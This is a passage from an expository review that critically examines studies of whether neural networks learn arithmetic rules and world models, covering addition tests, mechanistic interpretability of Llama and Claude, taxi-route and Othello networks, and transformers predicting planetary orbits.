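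The GPT-2 that scored 100% and the GPT-2 that failed are different networks, trained on different data. Leave-square-out therefore tests a training method, and only indirectly a finished network. The failure makes it less likely that the first network had learned addition, because the same method didn't produce addition from a larger set of sums. But the first network might have learned more from examples spread over the whole table. Outsiders can't use this test on a commercial model, because they can't remove examples from its training data.

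### Unit rules

Even someone who follows a rule has to memorise some facts. To add 42 and 57 column by column, one must know that 2 + 7 is 9 and 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts "unit rules". They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of unit rules that a reasonably sized training set can easily cover.

Column addition needs at most 200 unit rules, because each of the 100 pairs of digits can occur with or without an incoming carry. A model that memorises whole sums needs a separate entry for every pair of numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. For numbers below 100, however, the table is finite, with 10,000 entries, so the criterion depends on what counts as easy to cover.

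A few missing unit rules could also explain the hole. The removed square contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5. A model that adds by columns, but learns a separate table for the tens column, would have seen no examples of 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 5 + 5 in that column. It would then fail on these sums even if it never relied on similar ones. Moving the square wouldn't prevent this, because any 21 consecutive numbers include a full set of ten with the same tens digit. The smaller square, from 45 to 55, leaves examples of every combination in the training data, so this explanation also predicts that the hole will disappear.

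Two results count against the column explanation. If the model lacked 4 + 4 in the tens column, 41 + 41 should be about as hard as 44 + 44, but GPT-2 did well near the edge of the square. Hu and colleagues also doubled the range of numbers to about 200, enlarged the square in proportion, and still found holes. In that range, each tens digit occurs in two places, such as 50–59 and 150–159, and the square is too small to cover both, so the training data still contained every combination of tens digits. The column explanation could hold only if the model had learned separate tables for two-digit and three-digit numbers.

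A direct control would put eight sums back into the original training data, two for each missing combination of tens digits, one with a carry from the units column and one without. If accuracy recovered across the whole square, the model had lacked unit rules. If accuracy recovered only on sums close to those eight, the model was relying on nearby examples.

Missing unit rules do seem to explain the results when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the column steps before its answer, a format called a scratchpad. Accuracy rose in the original square, and the hole became two triangles where almost every answer was wrong. The model got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and on 57 + 58, which requires 5 + 5 + 1. Neither step occurred in that column in training.

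Hu and colleagues call this a failure to learn rules, because the model only repeats steps it has already seen. By their own criterion, though, a model that needs a couple of hundred steps, all easy to include in training, should count as rule-based. The model's failure is narrower. It had seen 5 + 5 produce a carry in the units column but did not apply this in the tens column.

The researchers also gave models the rule directly, by putting a short program for column addition in the prompt and training the models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on only 100 examples, none longer than five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of random 12-digit sums right. Its remaining mistakes look like slips. The model always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly, for instance by deleting two digits from a list instead of one, and this happened more often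 in long sums. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 can follow a procedure for addition, but it doesn't show that the model had already learned one.

### Swapping the two numbers

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, used tests that also work on finished models. They built 100,000 sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. Twelve leading models got between 73.8% and 99.8% right with ordinary digits. They then checked three things they would expect of any model that follows the rule: it should give the same answer to A + B as to B + A (commutativity), its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer, and it should do equally well when other symbols replace the digits.

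In the commutativity test, both orders of a sum have the same digits, the same carries and an equally familiar format, so a model that can solve one should solve the other. But a model that makes random mistakes will also fail the test, because it will sometimes get only one order right.

According to Yan and colleagues, models violated commutativity in up to 20% of cases. That figure is close to the average for three small models, and the worst of them, Llama 3.1-8B, reached 27%. This model gets only about 43% of ordinary sums right. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, it would get exactly one version right in this share of pairs:

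2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 49%

Even if we count violations in only one direction, independent mistakes would produce a rate of about 25%. We can therefore learn little from the observed rate beyond the model's low accuracy.

Repeating the questions gives much better evidence. Yan and colleagues asked for each sum ten times, with some randomness in how the model chose its output. They then counted the pairs that a model got right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other. If its chance of success, p, is the same in both orders, the probability of this is:

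2 × [p × (1 − p)]^10

This is never more than about two in a million, so we should expect no such pairs among 50,000. Llama 3.3-70B had 1,771. The order of the numbers clearly affects that model's answers, so it departs from addition on those sums. It got them right in the other order, so the digits and carries were not too hard for it. Two smaller Llama models had only one and six such pairs because their answers varied more from one attempt to the next, not because they were better at addition.

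### Accuracy and length

Yan and colleagues report that many models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits and then improved at 8 to 10, which they take as a sign that the models use separate tricks for different lengths. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show this pattern. Its accuracy falls from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine, stays there until 13, and drops to 52% at 19. It then rises to 58% at 20, perhaps because the test used no numbers above 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19), so every 20-digit number in it begins with 1.

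A real rebound wouldn't prove that a model lacks the rule either. Many language models process numbers in chunks of several digits, called tokens, so a sum's difficulty may depend on how its numbers divide into chunks. One could test this by putting spaces between the digits. If the rebound disappeared, the cause would be the way the model processes numbers.

### Letters instead of digits

For the third test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 1996 became "dcce". The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to add in columns and carry, and gave two worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

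| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy with symbols fell to 7.5% or less, but the full results include several higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, got more than half the sums right.

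Yan and colleagues conclude that the models add by matching patterns of familiar digits and haven't learned an abstract rule. The scores do show that skill with ordinary digits doesn't transfer easily to a new notation. But the letter task also requires a model to split each string into letters, look up each column in a list of 55 sums, keep track of the carries and write the answer in letters. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that handled each column correctly 85% of the time would get 61% of three-digit sums right but only about 9% of 15-digit ones.

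The longer prompt may cause some of the drop in scores when letters replace digits. When Yan and colleagues added instructions and worked examples to sums with ordinary digits, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying correctly fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the version. Comparing letters in a long prompt with digits in a short one therefore doesn't separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of the prompt.

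Two controls would help separate them. In one, the model would get the same long prompt with ordinary digits, and in the other, it would only translate letters into digits and back. If a model passed both and still failed to add in letters, the problem would more likely be with the addition.

The answer format can also affect scores. After fine-tuning on sums written in letters, Qwen2.5-7B got 31% of them right, but its score on ordinary digits fell from 83% to zero. The model may have started answering in letters, since training on one notation is unlikely to have erased everything it had learned about addition in the other.

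### Symbols that spell out a question

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) made the symbols misleading as well as unfamiliar. Each prompt contained a dictionary from digits to new symbols, followed by a sum written in those symbols. In one of the hardest prompts, the sum was written as "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". "What" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and "word" for the equals sign, so the sum was 34825 + 6071. A model could answer in digits or in the new symbols.

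The researchers used the same five sums at every level of difficulty, with numbers of three to five digits, and ran each prompt ten times. Each figure in the table is the percentage of those 50 answers that were correct.

| What the symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unconnected words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
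| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o got 94% right with meaningless symbols, so unfamiliar symbols alone don't stop it from adding. It got only 9.6% right in the letter test of Yan and colleagues, probably because the numbers were longer, it had to answer in letters, or it had no dictionary with which to translate the sum and add in the usual way.

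The top row is also a control for the rows below it. The sums are the same and the model still has to translate them, so the unfamiliar notation can't explain why GPT-4o's accuracy drops to 40%. The misleading meanings are the likely cause, although De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that punctuation and phrases such as "answer in one word" may also have an effect.

These errors still don't show that the models lack the rule of addition, because a model can mistranslate a sum and then add correctly. De Leeuw and colleagues also tried a few of the prompts on o3, a newer model, which answered 9496 instead of 40896 to the one about France. They present this as a failure to compute the sum, but 9496 is 3425 + 6071. The model seems to have dropped the 8, whose symbol was "the", and then added the remaining numbers correctly.

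This is a single answer, but researchers could test whether each wrong answer is the correct sum of slightly misread numbers. They could also ask the model to write down the translated problem first, and mark the translation and the addition separately.

De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning, which goes well beyond their results. The o1 model got every sum it attempted right, and its only three failures came when it answered the question in the sentence instead of doing the sum. The samples are also effectively small, because 50 answers to five sums are far from independent. A score of 40% could mean that a model always failed on the same three sentences. GPT-4o and R1 also have identical scores in four of the five rows, an odd coincidence that the paper doesn't explain.

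Only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, ever answered the sentence instead of the sum. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning may make this more likely because it repeats the misleading words. That is possible, but o1 was also the most accurate of the four models, and the models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without written reasoning.

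### Newer models and written working

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* compares models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on sums written in letters by only two points, from 9% to 11%, and its score on ordinary digits fell from 98% to 91%. The gain on letters was larger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, which scored 27% against 4% for Llama 3.3-70B. Its score on ordinary digits was also a little lower.

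More recently, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models on plain addition. The test used 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with an instruction to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made some mistakes by 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and so could use an ordinary program to do the addition.

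The paper takes these errors as evidence that current architectures, data and training methods aren't enough for a model to learn to add accurately. But an instruction to give only the answer makes the test resemble mental arithmetic. A person who understands column addition would also struggle to add two 50-digit numbers without writing anything down. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models can add when they write out their working. The sums were also random, so they contain few long carries, a weakness shared by the early tests of the Neural GPU.

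All these models date from 2025 or earlier. There seem to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026 on swapped numbers, replaced digits or long sums, with or without written reasoning. Stronger models may well have overcome some of the failures above.

### A bag of heuristics

Answers alone can't show which algorithm a model uses, so some researchers have looked for mechanistic evidence, which comes from the model's internal computation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama 3-8B, on arithmetic with numbers up to about 1,000. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. They used these measurements to identify a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it answered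 correctly.

Most of the arithmetic took place in individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron important for 226 − 68 responded whenever the result was between 150 and 180, and others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron gave slight support to some of the possible answers, or passed on information that later neurons used, and together they made 158 the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both a memorised table of sums and the column method.

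The researchers checked this by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell by less on other problems. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between neurons and patterns, because it shows that the model uses these neurons to produce its answers. The researchers also found a likely reason for the model's mistakes. On problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave less support to the right answer on average, though there was no shortage of them.

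This evidence reveals the procedure and helps predict where it will fail, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is unlikely to help with results in the millions.

The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* may still be too strong, because rough clues can combine to give an exact answer. If one clue narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers and another gives its last digit, only one number fits. A model that always combined its clues correctly would compute addition for every number in its range, using an unusual algorithm. The evidence that Llama 3-8B lacks the rule is therefore its mistakes rather than its use of heuristics.

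Llama 3 receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits, which may also have encouraged this method. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

Yan (2025; not the Yan who ran the letter test) reached a different conclusion in *Addition in Four Movements*, another study of a Llama 3 model. Yan trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity as it added longer numbers. The classifiers could identify the sum of each column and whether there was a carry from the middle layers, and the digits of the result from deeper layers. Accuracy typically peaked at around 95%. Yan interprets this as evidence that the model computes its answers in stages and doesn't just match patterns.

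The two findings are partly compatible, because a bag of heuristics also computes an answer. But a classifier only shows that the carry information is present, and the model may not use it. A better test would be to switch off that information and check whether the answer changes as expected.

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) looked for changes of method within a single model. Gemma-2-2b's accuracy fell steadily as numbers grew from one digit to eight, so it would pass Yan and colleagues' length test. But different components mattered most when the two numbers had equal lengths, when one had a single digit, and in all other cases. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, which is another failure of commutativity.

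Sun and colleagues infer that Gemma uses different algorithms for these groups of sums. However, they examined only attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention heads mostly copied the numbers to the end of the prompt, and the arithmetic happened elsewhere. Gemma may therefore collect the digits in different ways but add them in the same way.

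### The method a model describes

Asking a model how it adds would be much easier than testing it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes researchers trying this with the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

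The researchers found a different process inside the model. One path estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel path computed the last digit, 5. The model then combined the two to get 95.

Both methods give the same answer, but the model's explanation describes the one it didn't use. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A fluent explanation of carrying is therefore weak evidence that a model carries. When researchers ask a model to state the rule behind its answer to a grid puzzle, the same question arises of whether it used that rule.

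Unlike an explanation given after the answer, written working can affect the answer, because a model can use the steps it has already written to produce the next ones. The scratchpad version of GPT-2 failed on exactly the sums whose written steps had been missing from its training, which suggests that the steps affected its answers.

Inside Claude, the component that combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 was also active in texts without any plus sign, a generality that a test of written sums would miss. In one text, the model was predicting the year of a journal's 36th volume, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

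Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The experiment with the journal is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path. Carrying is harder to rule out, because it could happen in the part of the computation that the method doesn't capture.

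## Street maps and planetary orbits: good predictions without the underlying law

A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence sometimes seems to learn about whatever produced the sequence. A network that predicts taxi routes well may have learned the street map, and one that predicts orbits well may have learned the law of gravitation. Researchers call such knowledge a world model. Some use the term to mean that the network's outputs always agree with the map or the law, which is a claim about a rule. Others mean that the network represents the map or the law internally and uses it to make its predictions, which is a claim about mechanism.

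### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi directions, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination, a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

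All three networks proposed a legal next move nearly 100% of the time. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current junction in 91% to 99% of cases.

But a network can choose legal moves without tracking the current position. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

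### A map with four junctions

Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square, with two-way streets along every side except the north.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | south to C |
| B (north-east) | south to D |
| C (south-west) | north to A, east to D |
| D (south-east) | north to B, west to C |

This table describes a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states (here the junctions), a set of symbols (the moves), a starting state, and a table showing which state each symbol leads to from each state. Any move missing from the table is illegal. The Manhattan map has about 21 million states because each state includes the taxi's destination as well as its current junction. The destination is included because the end marker is legal only there.

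The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that we can tell whether two routes lead to the same state just by looking at what may follow them. In an automaton with no redundant states, routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when this holds for every continuation x:

s₁ followed by x is legal if and only if s₂ followed by x is legal

For example, a driver who starts at C can go north and then south, or east and then west. Both routes end at C, so the same continuations are legal after both.

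Junctions A and B are harder to tell apart because "south" is the only legal move from either, but the sequence "south, east" is legal from A and not from B. A network that confused A with B would pass any test of the next move at these junctions, but could get the following move wrong.

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The compression test uses two random routes of equal length that end at the same junction and have the same destination. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the network after one route, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the network gives any of these moves a probability of 1% or less after the other route.

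The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states and the shortest continuations that separate them, such as "south, east" for A and B. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that actually separate the states. The table gives all scores as percentages.

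| Training routes | Legal next move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The random-walk network told states apart very well, but for half the states it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. Its score on this second measure, compression, was 100% when the test covered only the next move.

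The low distinction scores of the shortest-path networks are less informative than they look. A perfect route-finder with a perfect map would give almost no probability to legal moves that lead the wrong way, so it would reject many legal continuations and have low recall. Compression is a fairer test because the shortest way to finish a trip depends only on the current junction and the destination. However, the test routes take random turns, unlike any routes in the networks' training data.

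The results also depend on the 1% threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 79% on compression, 100% on distinction precision and 97% on recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 99%, but recall fell to 11% because the network accepted nearly everything. Vafa and colleagues rightly say that no threshold gives a perfect result, but a compression score of 79% is a much milder failure than 50%.

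### Detours and the reconstructed map

A driver who knows the streets can cope with a detour. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could too by sometimes replacing its chosen move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes for different probabilities of a detour at each move.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
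|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path rides average roughly 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of rides should include one. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most of the rides that had one. This is strong evidence that the shortest-path network had not learned a map it could use from anywhere. The random-walk network did far better, though with a 75% chance of a detour at each move, its score fell to 51% when the detours used the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability.

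Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They generated 6,400 routes and used real streets where they fit. When a route included an illegal move, their program added a new street that made as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The map for the random-walk network included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

As a control, they took correct routes and relabelled a random move in some of them, at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so they concluded that the network's errors weren't just occasional copying mistakes from a correct map. But this control covers only one kind of mistake. A network with a perfect map might still lose track of its position and continue as if it were at another junction. The program could represent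 that jump only by drawing a street that doesn't exist.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found evidence that this happens. They found that the random-walk network's internal activity had a distinct pattern for each junction. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of junctions.

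They also tested whether the network uses the patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its real junction with the pattern for a junction from which a different move would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that was right for the new junction. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when they used patterns for random junctions.

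The network also represents the streets between junctions. Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for one junction, gave the network a move, and looked at which of 4,516 junction patterns grew most. The correct next junction's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The map was reconstructed from trips whose starting points and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network's position signal became weak when the taxi had already made many moves but was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Patterns for other junctions then interfered, and the network sometimes made a move that was legal at another junction but not at the current one. Detours caused the same problem by pushing the taxi away from its destination.

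The compression test was also less direct than it seemed. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In all 146, the network's internal activity showed the correct junction at the end of both routes. In another experiment, they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, and the compression score fell from 98% to 17%. The failures came mainly from errors later in the long continuations.

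Rare errors can have a large effect on this test. If each of the 30 continuations has 70 moves, the test checks 2,100 moves for each pair. With independent errors at a rate p, half the pairs would fail when:

(1 − p)^2100 = 0.5

This gives p ≈ 0.00033, or one error in about 3,000 moves. So a network can score 50% on compression even if it nearly always treats the two routes alike.

Whether the random-walk network has a world model depends on whether the term describes its outputs or its mechanism. Its outputs still fall short, because it made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long trips, but Beckmann and colleagues have good evidence that it has a map and uses it. This is a better case for separating competence from performance than the Neural GPU's trouble with long carries, because strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of legal trips from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression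 score from 52% to 69%. The remaining failures show that this repair was incomplete, or that the network has problems besides losing track of its position.

That defence doesn't work for the two networks trained on shortest paths. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of junctions in one and 17.1% in the other. These low figures may be partly due to the method, since Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the current junction in more than 90% of cases for both networks. But the networks' poor handling of detours also suggests that they lack a usable map.

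Other researchers have tried to improve the results by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a deeper, narrower transformer and found that extra depth helped a great deal and extra width hardly at all. Its main method also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two such deep networks and found that this addition raised the share of streets they could read, from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised the compression score only from 52% to 56%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when a network learns to predict several moves at once. With a further change to the training, its networks also coped better with detours, but only at a detour rate of 1%, where the original random-walk network was already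 right 99% of the time.

### An Othello network that passes

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two existing networks that predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. The state is the board position. One had trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both networks made only legal moves when they played without interference.

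| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |
| Synthetic | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network trained on synthetic games recovered the true rules. The detour test supports this conclusion because the network still produced valid games in 99% of cases when half its moves were replaced at random. Its success matters for the taxi results because it shows that the tests aren't too strict for a transformer to do well on.

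Good players avoid many legal moves, so championship games provide a network with little evidence for distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones. Training on shortest paths has the same drawback. But the two Othello datasets also differ in size. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones, about 180 times as many. Comparing networks trained on the two datasets therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of game from the effect of the number of games.

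The test positions also favoured the synthetic network. Vafa and colleagues took the positions from 1,000 random games, and the compression test used only those that occurred in at least two games. Random games rarely reach the same position after the first several moves, so the 98% comes mostly from opening positions.

They also tried the tests on large language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on compression. To pass, it had to give matching judgements on five statements after two differently worded descriptions of the same situation. If it judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass about this often:

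(0.84² + 0.16²)^5 ≈ 21%

So the score shows that GPT-4's judgements were unreliable, but random slips could explain it as well as an incoherent picture of the seats.

### What a network treats as alike

The taxi and Othello tests measure a network's behaviour on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how a network learns a new task. If a network has learned about the Othello board, then after a little training on a new question about the board, it should give the same answer for any two games that led to the same position.

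Their inductive bias probe does this with invented questions. For Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples. They then recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and calculated two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction, if the games reach the same position)

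distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, if the games reach different positions)

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. No single prediction counts as right or wrong, because the examples don't determine the labels of unseen positions. The scores only measure which games the network treats as alike.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer that learned the same labels without first training on the games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves did not improve either score.

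The trained transformer tended to group positions by their legal moves. Its score for distinguishing different positions was 0.46 when the positions allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. On the four-junction map, this would be like partly confusing A with B. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping inside the taxi network, where junctions with the same legal moves had similar patterns. They think this makes the network more robust, because if it mistakes one junction for another, its next move is often still legal.

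### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravitation

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

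Two different rules could give such predictions. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to much else. A network that has learned the law should easily predict the force on a planet.

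Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The search produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

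They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The poor force predictions support their claim that it didn't adapt as a Newtonian model would, but the five formulas are weaker evidence. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a formula search can give unstable results when no short formula fits well. The control shows that the search works on accurate predictions. A better test would be to also run the search on Newtonian forces with random errors as large as the network's. If that also gave five strange formulas, the variety in the network's formulas would show only that its predictions were inaccurate.

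The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A light planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit, since a planet twice as heavy would follow nearly the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their movements. The search still gave a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁ / exp(r). In the test on our solar system, they had also rescaled the forces for each planet, so the network didn't need the masses.

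In a smaller test, three reasoning models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received, for each of five systems, a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times. They had to fill in the missing forces, and their answers were mostly poor. These models had certainly met Newton's law in their training text, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the test shows whether they recognised that the law applied rather than whether they knew it.

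### Does fine-tuning show what the network had learned?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. A network might use one method to predict orbits, then learn a cruder one when fine-tuned on a few new examples. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, training only a linear probe to predict the force from the network's internal activity. This recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance. In their tests on unfamiliar systems, linear probes gave correlations above 0.90, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

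They also found that after fine-tuning, activity in the network's deeper layers no longer resembled the original. The fine-tuned network had switched from relying on quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, to relying on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning could also hide a failure in the original network. In a simulation of an exploding star, the original network had failed to predict the physics, but a fully fine-tuned version still scored well on the new task.

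The Othello results also suggest that the two kinds of test measure different things. A network trained on synthetic games nearly passed the Myhill–Nerode tests, but a different transformer, trained on what seems to be the same collection of games, did badly on the inductive bias probe. Yet this second transformer learned to answer some real questions about the board much better than an untrained one did. For example, after fine-tuning, it identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Its training had taught it something useful about the board, although the probe showed no benefit.

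Vafa and colleagues can reply that they set out to test how a network adapts, because people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. This is a fair defence of the probe and of their claim that the orbit network doesn't tend to use Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the network doesn't use force when it predicts orbits.

The linear probe that Internò and colleagues used can detect information that the network doesn't use, as can the classifiers that Yan used to find carries in Llama 3. A better test would be to change the represented force, much as the earlier edit moved the taxi to another junction, and check whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires.

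### Kepler's rule or Newton's

A linear probe can also miss a law that a network represents in some other form, or one that nobody thought to look for. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original design made Newton's law hard to learn. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols, the R² was only about 0.86, and the recovered points of a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud.

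They argue that a network without accurate distances can't calculate gravity. But they examined only the representations at the input, and later layers could combine these in more complicated ways. The network predicted orbits accurately, so it could somehow locate a planet well, and Internò and colleagues did find information about force deeper in the network.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to make the networks more robust. They varied how many past positions each network could use, and used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse in each one. The table gives approximate R² values.

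| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the network given a long history fits an ellipse and continues along it, as Kepler might have done, while the network given only two positions computes a force, as in Newton's theory. If so, a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different rule that is equally correct for these orbits.

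The evidence for a Newtonian network is less impressive than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For short time steps, a planet's next position is roughly:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Acceleration is proportional to force in these simulations, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the force. Even so, the result shows that limiting the history changes what the network represents.

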